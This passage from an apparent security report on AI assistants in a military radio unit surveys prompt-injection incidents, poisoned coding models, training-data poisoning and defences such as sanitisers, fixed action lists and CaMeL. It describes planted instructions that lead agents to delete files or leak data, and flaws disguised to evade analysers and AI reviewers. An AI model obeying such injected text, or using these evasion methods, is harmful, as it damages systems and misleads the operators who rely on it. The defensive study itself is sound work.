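Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in the tools programmers use to discuss their work. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, describes a demonstration in which text in a public bug report led an agent to post private data in a public comment. No attacks using this method have been confirmed so far. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text in Microsoft's development service could make an agent use a developer's permissions to open sensitive data.

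Shah describes a 2025 incident in which somebody planted a prompt in an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt contained instructions to delete stored files and shut down cloud servers. Cleaning the logs would not have stopped this attack, because the prompt was in the assistant's own software.

### Marking and screening untrusted text

The simplest defence is to put each log field between labels and tell the model that anything inside them is data. This adds almost no overhead and helped in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, but the model can still follow instructions inside the labels. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that labelling data and training a model to ignore injected instructions both generally depend on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee.

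A screening program can read logs, tickets and alerts before the AI does and block anything suspicious. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests one that uses a language model to judge the text. It caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25.0% for the same model without the screening layer, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines.

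This looks far better than the filters in *LogJack*, but the attacks were different. Koutidis and colleagues took most of theirs from public collections of harmful requests and put them in log entries. Such requests look out of place in a log, whereas a false repair note does not. The screening also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A technician could wait that long, but the delay would rule out uses such as checking logins.

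### Sanitising by structure

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a sanitiser that replaces outside text in log lines with neutral labels before the agent reads them. Software writes most log lines from fixed templates, so the sanitiser can find the outside text without judging whether it is malicious. In a line reporting that a user is not registered, for example, only the user's name comes from outside, so it becomes a label such as "User 12".

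To find the fields that contain outside text, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public input of the application and searches the telemetry for it. A language model then writes a pattern that separates the outside text from the rest of the line, and a person should check the result. While the system runs, labels replace the outside text. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 40 times. Engineers can consult the original log.

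With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. To check that the agent still worked, the researchers gave it 12 tasks with no attack, three times each. It completed 18 of the 36 runs with raw logs and 17 of 36 with sanitised ones. But the 12 tasks came from only two faults, so this is limited evidence about faults in general. The method also misses any input that the defender forgot to test, may fail on logs with no regular format, and does not protect against a malicious tool or a poisoned document.

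Replacing untrusted text with labels suits the radio unit's device logs well. The assistant rarely needs an unknown device's self-reported name, and a label would still show that the same device tried to join repeatedly. Labels suit security alerts less well, because the attacker's text is often the evidence of the attack. If the sanitiser replaced a suspicious web request with "Request 7", the assistant could not tell what the attacker had tried to do. An ordinary detection program would have to examine the raw request and pass on only its finding, chosen from a fixed list.

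Tickets are harder still, because people write the whole description in their own words. The unit could give the assistant only the fields that technicians fill in from menus, such as the radio's model, software version and fault code, and leave the description to people. The assistant would miss useful detail, so this makes most sense for tickets that arrive by email or from outside the unit.

### Limiting the assistant to fixed actions

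A model that cannot write commands can do less damage when an injection succeeds. Koutidis and colleagues built a security system in which the model only chooses an action from a short list, such as blocking a network address, stopping a program or disabling an account, and names the target. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right form, inserts it into a prepared command, and then checks the completed command.

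The test used 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and a person had to approve each action before it was carried out. The model proposed 41 actions, and 36 of them were correct proposals to block the address behind a series of password guesses. One tried to stop a program but named the wrong target, which the format check would have rejected. The other four responded to the misuse of a valid account. The model should have proposed disabling the account, but it proposed blocking the attacker's address, which would leave the account open to use from another address.

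The paper counts these four as contained because blocking an address is a permitted action. That is too generous for a system meant to stop intruders. The list of permitted actions kept the model from inventing a dangerous command, but it did not make the model's choice correct, and the software would have accepted all four. The software could also accept an order to block a legitimate server, because it checks only an address's format.

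A useful check for the radio unit has to cover the value itself. If the permitted action is "set the timeout to N seconds", checking only that N is a whole number would allow both 3 and 30. The software should compare N with the approved value for that radio and software version, and refuse the change if they differ or no approved value exists.

The unit should also enforce limits through permissions, not only through the prompt. Telling the models in *LogJack* not to make repairs stopped most of them from issuing planted commands, but Llama still issued them in 30% of trials. If the assistant's account can only read logs, it cannot change a radio whatever the model writes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, finds fairly strong evidence for assistants that read and diagnose, and much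 less complete evidence for those that change configurations. This is a good reason to begin with read-only access. If the assistant is later allowed to make changes, a person should approve them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model to plan actions and another to read untrusted text. Suppose a technician asks the assistant to find out why the relay radios lose contact and to add the answer to an open ticket. The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but no logs. It writes a short program that fetches the log, sends it to the second model to identify the likely cause, and adds the reply to the ticket. The second model reads the log but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.

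If the log contains an instruction to email the network's configuration to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no email step and the second model cannot add one. The software also labels each value with its source and, before every action, can apply rules about where that value may be used. For example, a rule might forbid using text from a log as an email address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls this information-flow control.

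Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where several agents divide the work, running 949 attack trials on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in every agent, the average fell to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and the researchers cite a test in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model.

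The remaining 0.2% came from a gap between agents. In a separate demonstration with three agents, all using CaMeL, a user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator then put the resulting summary inside its order to the third agent, which treated the whole order as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data separately, and the software blocks any instruction built from a tool's output. With this fix, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models.

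Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate on a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for one agent, as comparable to that of an unprotected system.

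Troubleshooting fits this design especially poorly because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A technician who finds interference in the log will look somewhere different from one who finds a power failure. The planning model cannot see the log, so it has to write out every possibility in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes plans of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans were about four times as long as those for the AgentDojo benchmark, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

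### A permitted action based on a false diagnosis

CaMeL controls which actions the assistant can take, but the second model still has to interpret the log. If the log contains the false explanation about the timeout, that model may reply that a 3-second timeout will fix the fault. The program then writes this in the ticket as planned, so the technician gets bad advice even though no unauthorised action has taken place.

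Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give this gap a name. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing two properties: the assistant acts only on the user's instructions, and data goes only where it is allowed. CaMeL does not enforce a third, which they call judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the assistant reads, and *J* its conclusion. If an attacker adds text *δ* that has no bearing on the right answer, the conclusion should stay the same:

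*J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)*

In one example, a paper under review includes a sentence calling it the best work in its field. The sentence is not an instruction, but it may still raise the score an AI reviewer gives the paper.

Even this property would not be enough for technical advice, because it covers only added text that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as praise or an unsupported claim about the timeout. It does not cover false measurements. If the log falsely shows replies arriving in 1 second, a careful engineer who trusted it might also conclude that a 3-second timeout was safe, and better reasoning about the same log would not reveal the error.

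Foerster and colleagues show how false observations can steer a protected plan. Many of their plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice. An attacker who puts a fake notice in an advertisement can get the agent to click it and land on a malicious site. The agent has followed its plan, but the attacker has chosen which step to trigger. A radio plan that allows either a new timeout or a visit to the radio site could go wrong in the same way.

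| Defence | Order to send out the configuration | False explanation recommending 3 seconds | False reply times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking fields as untrusted | Sometimes stops it | Sometimes stops it | Does not stop it |
| Sanitising by structure | Stops it in the fields it covers | Stops it in the fields it covers | Does not stop it if the number comes from a trusted field |
| Fixed actions | Stops it if sending files is not on the list | Stops the change only if the software checks the value | Stops the change only if the software checks the value |
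| CaMeL | Stops it if the plan has no such step | Stops it only with an added rule about values | Stops it only with an added rule about values |

These defences are worth combining for the radio unit because they fail in different places. The sanitiser can remove outside text from device logs, a read-only account can prevent changes, and the table of approved settings can catch a timeout of 3 seconds in the answer. If no approved value exists, the unit needs a second measurement that the attacker cannot easily alter. The radio at the other end of the link keeps its own log, so a technician can compare the reply times in the two logs.

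## Checking advice before acting on it

Some corrupted advice will get past the controls on the model, the document store and the logs. If the assistant then wrongly recommends a 3-second timeout, the technician has to notice the error or a test has to reveal it. In experiments, programmers and physicians have often missed such errors, even in subjects they knew well.

### Programmers with a poisoned coding assistant

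In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks: encrypting social security numbers, looking up student records in a database, and finding the internet address behind a domain name. Ten developers had an assistant that wrote whole blocks of code on request, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants to suggest insecure code for these tasks, without telling the participants. The developers had ten years' experience on average, and 12 of them worked in cybersecurity.

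The table shows how many developers left each flaw in their finished code. The figures in brackets give the share who took the flaw from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Block-writing assistant | Line-completing assistant | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Running a stranger's database commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
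| Running a stranger's system commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The database row shows no harm from the poisoning, because developers without a tool made the same mistake just as often. The other rows show a large difference, but no group had an unpoisoned assistant, so some of the difference may come from a general habit of pasting generated code. The 70% in the last row may be slightly low. The researchers counted one developer's code as secure because it rejected two special characters, although others would still let an attacker add a command.

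Security knowledge gave little protection. None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a safe encryption key. Interviews afterwards showed that most of the specialists already knew about the security problems in the tasks, but they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One developer avoided the assistant on the domain-name task and wrote safe code. She said that starting with the tool would have made its suggestion seem like the only option.

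People were probably less careful than they would be at work, since the tasks were unrelated to their jobs and paid $12. A smaller study in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), the paper that introduced CodeBreaker, had similar results. Nine of the ten programmers using a poisoned model accepted at least one of its two planted flaws, and the tenth edited the code but left the flaws in. Six of the ten had security experience. Everyone used the poisoned model on the first task and a clean one on the second, so any difference in results could be due to the model or the task.

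The poisoned models in both studies are now old and weak, but the finding that participants failed to check the code may be less outdated. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess security. None of their programs was fully secure, even though no one had planted flaws.

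### Physicians and citations that support the error

Medical researchers have run the most recent trials with deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted the AI. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

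Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An attacker who corrupts only one answer gets the same advantage, because the assistant's other answers are correct and lead users to trust it.

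The most important result for a system with a document store comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested 46 physicians with a RAG assistant. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the assistant did much more good than harm. But in 48 cases a physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported the assistant.

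Nobody had planted these errors. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that citations give weak protection against retrieval poisoning. A false repair ticket supplies both the wrong timeout and a citation for it, so a technician who opens the citation will find "3 seconds" there and trust the answer more.

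Showing people more material does not necessarily help them judge an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. The AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of trials, and the published figures imply that participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice.

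### Military judgements

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. Participants then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most.

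The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. Their evidence is indirect because the percentages include switches after both correct and wrong advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds with two possible answers, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so deferring to the AI may have been sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separately counted switches that followed wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of the trials where they received it, and the public in 18.2%.

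This is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar, so the earlier figures may overstate how readily people would follow such advice today. The cadets had also received military training and AI instruction. They switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested system is reasonable if it hasn't been compromised, but a poisoned assistant that had passed its tests would carry the same description.

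### What people learn from experience

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether users stop trusting an assistant that keeps misleading them depends on whether they learn the right answers. Participants discussed a series of difficult two-choice questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right AI 38%.

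These were general reasoning questions, and the first experiment used students, so experts may do better in their own field. But a radio technician often gets misleading feedback, because a bad setting that works on the bench may not fail until days later, on someone else's shift. The unit can improve the feedback by telling the technician what happened to the radio a week after the repair.

### Checking code

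Because people miss so much, programmers should begin with checks that do not depend on their attention. Insecure code can pass coding benchmarks and tests of whether a program works. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, all but one of the developers' programs worked correctly, including the insecure ones. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a test of AI-written server programs, in which attackers could exploit about half of the programs that worked. A security test has to supply the kind of input an attacker would use and check that the program rejects it.

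Static analysers catch some of these flaws, but an attacker can test the code against the same analysers first. The CodeBreaker researchers disguised 15 types of flaw until three analysers found none of them. They then tried two analysers they had not used to design the disguises. One, CodeQL, caught 38% of the disguised versions of one flaw and 18% of another, but missed every version of several others. A second analyser is therefore worth running, especially if outsiders do not know which one the organisation uses.

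AI review has changed faster than any other check. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot's reviewer often missed critical flaws, including database queries that let a stranger run commands, and mostly commented on style and typing errors. That result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, since it covers one early product. Even a good AI reviewer needs to know what the code should do. It can recognise an unsafe database query from general knowledge, but if a script sets a radio's timeout to 3 when it should be 30, nothing in the script shows the error.

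A human reviewer can look for errors of this kind by writing down the expected settings before reading the code. The developer who avoided the assistant did much the same. A reviewer using this method will still miss flaws they do not understand and wrong values they also believe are correct.

### Trying configuration changes and diagnoses

The unit can test a new setting on a replica of the network before using it on the real one. The replica has to reproduce the conditions in which the setting matters, so two radios on a quiet bench are not enough. The unit can delay replies on the replica by as much as the real network does in its busiest hour. With that delay, a 3-second timeout should make the radios drop each other within minutes.

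The unit should apply a change that passes to one link first, preferably one it can do without, and leave it there through a busy period before changing other links. The unit also needs a way to restore the old setting that does not depend on the new one, because a bad timeout could cut the connection an administrator would use to correct it. Where the equipment allows it, the radio should restore the old setting automatically unless someone confirms the new one within, say, ten minutes. A technician should test this before making the change.

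Both methods miss failures that occur only under conditions absent from the trial, such as a particular date or a rare message. They also miss changes whose only effect is to weaken security. If the assistant recommends switching off a password check, the replica will still run normally, so someone also has to compare the change with the security rules.

A diagnosis needs a different check. Suppose the assistant says that the radios lose contact because the timeout is too long, and that shortening it to 3 seconds will fix the problem. This is plausible only if replies normally arrive well within 3 seconds. The technician can time the replies during a busy hour, and if many take 20 seconds, the advice is wrong. Measuring how often the radios lose contact would not help, because they would lose contact whether the explanation was true or false.

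The technician should choose the measurement before making the repair. Otherwise, they could take any improvement as proof that the repair worked, when restarting the radio to load the new setting may have temporarily cleared the fault. The measurement can also fail because the instrument is faulty, an attacker controls the log it writes to, or the fault does not occur while anyone is watching.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) applied a similar approach to AI systems that investigate security alerts. Missed attacks were strongly associated with failure to collect all the relevant evidence. The researchers built a system that must state its conclusion, which a judge in a separate context then reviews. The judge requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The researchers used existing public datasets and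 warn that the system may still decide wrongly if an attacker has influenced the evidence.

### Confirming a military assessment

Analysts often cannot test an intelligence assessment on a replica, so they need a second source with a separate origin. Suppose an assistant reports that a building is a command post and cites two documents. If both are based on the same intercepted message, the analyst has only one source. The analyst has to trace each claim back to the person, sensor or message that first produced it.

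A fresh image from another sensor would be better evidence than a third report. It should also be able to contradict the assessment. A picture of a building with a rooftop antenna fits a command post, but it also fits a telephone exchange. Even two independent sensors can be wrong in the same way if the enemy has built a decoy, and a correct observation may be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. The record should therefore give the time of each observation and the alternative explanations the analyst considered.

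### When two checks share a source

Organisations often add a second reviewer in the hope of multiplying their protection. Whether this works depends on what the two checks have in common. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 5 are corrupted. A test catches 70% of corrupted answers and a human reviewer catches 60%. If the checks are independent, the reviewer is as likely to catch an answer that the test missed as any other. The number of corrupted answers expected to pass both is

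5 × (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.6.

Now suppose the error comes from a corrupted manual and the reviewer compares every answer with that manual. The reviewer catches none of the five, and the expected number is

5 × (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0) = 1.5.

Two and a half times as many mistakes get through. The unit might not realise this, because it probably measured the reviewer's 60% catch rate on ordinary mistakes, which the reviewer would still catch at the same rate.

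Even with a clean manual, the test and the reviewer may catch some of the same errors. If the reviewer catches only errors that the test would also have caught, 1.5 corrupted answers still pass, but none pass if the reviewer's 60% includes everything the test misses. A reviewer who looks for errors the test cannot show is therefore a better choice than one who repeats the test more carefully.

The risk can also be more serious than the average of 0.6 suggests. If all five answers repeat the same false timeout, the test and the reviewer may each catch all five or none. At the same catch rates, there is then a 12% chance that all five pass and an 88% chance that none do. The average is still 0.6, but a unit that planned for an occasional single error could find the wrong timeout on five radios at once.

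A second AI model can fail for the same reasons as the first. If both read the same false ticket, the second will probably agree with the first, whichever company made it. Models can also share a weakness even when they read different documents. The CodeBreaker researchers disguised 30 flaws to get past GPT-4, then tested them on two models from other companies. Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Current models would probably catch more of those flaws, but attackers can also use current models to make new disguises.

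A second opinion does seem to help under better conditions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of its six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial does not show which of the two additions helped. The rating models could also draw on general medical knowledge, but there is no comparable general knowledge about the timeout on a private radio network.

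The unit should therefore give the second model the question and a separately obtained copy of the manual, but not the first model's answer or the passages it retrieved. A human analyst should work the same way. If the answers disagree, someone should trace each one to its source rather than take a majority vote, which can favour the corrupted answer.

### Matching the check to the action

Time pressure weakens every check that relies on people. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military research, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent verification when they have a lot else to think about. One of the security specialists in the poisoned-assistant experiment said, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution". People under time pressure should not also have to decide how much checking is enough, so the unit can decide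 this in advance, based on how much harm a wrong action could do and how easily someone could undo it.

| Possible harm | Easy to undo | Hard to undo, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Act, then watch the result | Check one source outside the assistant |
| Serious | Check one outside source, try the change on a replica, then apply it in stages | Require two checks with no shared source and approval from a named person |

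By this rule, rewording a status report needs only a glance. Changing the timeout on one spare radio is easy to undo. A military strike always belongs in the bottom right-hand box, and so does changing the timeout on every radio at once if that could cut off remote sites.

If there is no time for the required check, the technician should look for a smaller or more reversible action. When the relay link fails in a crisis, this might mean switching to a backup link or restoring the last working configuration, and leaving the timeout alone until someone has looked it up. If no safer action exists and waiting is also dangerous, a commander may have to act on the advice, but should know that nobody has checked it.

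Checking has to cost less than the harm it prevents. Let *C* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers the check catches, and *H* the harm a wrong answer does. The check is worthwhile when

*C < p × d × H.*

If 5 answers in 1,000 are corrupted and a five-minute test catches 70% of them, the test saves time on average when a corrupted answer would waste more than about 24 hours of work. A network failure that stops thirty people for a day wastes far more than that, and a clumsy sentence in a report wastes far less. If another 30 answers in 1,000 are wrong by accident and the test catches the same share of them, the threshold falls to about three and a half hours, which makes checking more worthwhile. The risk is higher than average for the critical questions that an attacker would target.

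A unit can check the assistant's advice and still save time if it checks the most dangerous answers most thoroughly. Suppose the assistant saves 20 minutes per answer, or 20,000 minutes over 1,000 answers. Checking every answer for two hours would take 120,000 minutes, and the unit would do better without the assistant. But if the unit checks 900 answers for one minute each, 90 for ten minutes each, and the 10 most dangerous for two hours each, checking takes 3,000 minutes and the unit keeps 85% of the time saved.

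A trial of Microsoft's own product gives some support for moving attention this way. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that security analysts working with an AI agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. An attacker is more likely to want the agent to call a malicious email harmless, so the unit should also check a sample of the emails it clears.

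The unit can also make each check easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A technician who has to search a 400-page manual for the timeout may trust the assistant instead. A printed card with the approved value for each radio and software version would take ten seconds to read, and an attacker who can edit the document store cannot change the card.

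## Testing the whole system and deciding whether it is fit for use

A card of approved values covers only the settings printed on it. For everything else, whoever approves the assistant needs to know how often a planted error gets past all the controls together, including the technician. The unit can measure this by planting errors in a copy of the system.

### Planting harmless errors in a copy

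The copy should have the same model version, document store, search software and permissions as the real system, but no connection to radios in service. Suppose the testers add repair tickets that give the timeout as 31 seconds instead of 30. The extra second does no harm, and no genuine document contains that number, so an answer that gives 31 seconds almost certainly drew on the false tickets. The testers keep a list of these tickets outside the system rather than labelling the tickets themselves, because a label could warn the model or the technician. Afterwards they erase the whole copy, so that no false ticket ends up in the real store or in next year's fine-tuning data.

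They then ask ordinary questions and count separately how often the search retrieves a false ticket, how often the answer repeats the number in it, and how often a technician sets that number on a test radio. The technicians should know they are taking part in a test, but not which answers are wrong. The invented figures below show the results of such a test before and after the unit adds a filter to the search.

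| What the testers count | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that retrieved a false ticket, out of 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Answers that repeated 31 seconds | 90 | 36 |
| Times a technician set 31 seconds | 60 | 30 |
| Genuine tickets wrongly blocked, out of 1,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly, out of 500 | 460 | 425 |

The filter halved the number of wrong settings. It also blocked 8% of the genuine tickets, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 92% to 85%. A report that gave only the attack success rate would leave out the blocked tickets and the lost accuracy.

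Technicians still usually used the wrong number when they saw it, in 30 of 36 cases (83%) with the filter and 60 of 90 (67%) without it. Perhaps the false tickets that got past the filter were also the most ordinary-looking. A stricter filter would remove more genuine tickets, so the unit might do better to add an independent check of the value.

An experienced technician may see nothing odd about a mild value like 31 seconds but reject 3 seconds on sight, so some trials, run on an isolated bench, should use a value that would matter in service.

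The unit should repeat the test after every change to the model, the search software, the standing instructions, the tools or the sources. It should reuse some questions so that the results are comparable, and include new ones because developers tend to tune a system to questions they have already seen.

Putting false tickets in the document store tests only retrieval. To learn what they would do in fine-tuning, the unit can fine-tune two throwaway copies of the model, one on a dataset that contains the false tickets and one on the same dataset with those tickets corrected. The second copy lets the testers separate the effect of the false content from that of the extra training.

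### Why question-and-answer checks are not enough

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared the obvious test for a falsehood in a model, asking about it directly, with what the model did when a decision depended on the same fact. They trained eight models, without using a trigger, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country they targeted. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model with true statements in place of the false ones.

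In the direct test, the researchers measured whether a model gave the true or the false capital a higher probability as the end of a sentence about the country. They then used a game called Guess the Capital, in which a simple program gets eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one, and has to pick the capital of a given country. The program contains no geographical information, so it relies on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. It picks the card that best fits those answers. The model never receives the full set of cards. Because the program always follows the same rule, its choice can change only if the model's answers change.

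| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game: true training, false training | True capital picked in game: true training, false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
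| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

In the direct test, the falsely trained models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, false training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of the gap is due to the game's design, because four of the seven questions separate the true card from the false one, and the false card normally wins only if at least three of those answers favour it. But on a single separating question, the smallest model still favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time. Judging these models by the direct test alone would have overestimated the damage to their decisions.

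A direct test can also make the more dangerous mistake of missing damage. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would have passed. But those facts were involved in 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and in 12 of 18 such games for the next model up. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in only about three games for the smallest model and one or two for the next. In the smallest model, false training had nearly erased the preference for the true capital on these facts, but not reversed it. A pass-or-fail result does not show that kind of shift, so testers should record how strongly a model prefers the right answer, or at least how often it gives that answer over many repeats.

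Some of the damage did not involve the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. If some of a model's answers fit one city and others fit another, they can lead the program to a third card. Similarly, a tester who searched a poisoned model's answers for "3 seconds" might overlook a recommendation of 12.

A poisoned model's answer can also depend on how the request is worded. One model correctly named the peso when Tian and Rizoiu asked only for Chile's currency, but gave Berlin and then the euro when they asked it to name the capital first. Over 231 such questions put to three poisoned models, details of the false city appeared in 63 answers when the prompt asked for the capital first and in one answer when it did not. A radio assistant might give the right timeout when asked for it directly but the wrong one when writing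 a full restart procedure. Besides asking direct questions, testers should have the assistant write procedures, review configuration files and choose which radio to repair first.

General benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the problem. Tian and Rizoiu taught a nine-billion-parameter model that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it then preferred the false location in all 12 tests. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.2 points below a copy trained on truthful content. Only two of the questions ask where the spleen is, and the model got both right. Both copies scored about eight points below the original model, so a tester without the truthful copy might have blamed the false content for a loss that came almost entirely from the extra training.

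Correcting a fact did not reliably correct the decisions that depended on it. In one experiment, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained further on the true statements. They then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Clean copies given the same extra training scored 88.4%. The poisoned copies had scored above 80% before the correction, so it made their decisions much worse even though they passed the direct test. When the false statements had instead appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The drop to 10.8% comes from three runs of one model, and other models in the study lost the ability to play after corrective training even without poisoning.

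The study also tested a real rumour from January 2020, when Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had reported various kinds of legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a small model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half. In a further experiment, a model learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the phrase appeared with the correct figure of 24.

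As training went on, the model trained on the posts mostly stopped giving 183 as the number of people charged. Its replies still led to wrong decisions when the researchers compared the reported number with fixed thresholds, and the errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Replies from the model trained on neutral text led to 68 errors out of 96, so the rumour accounted for only some of the errors.

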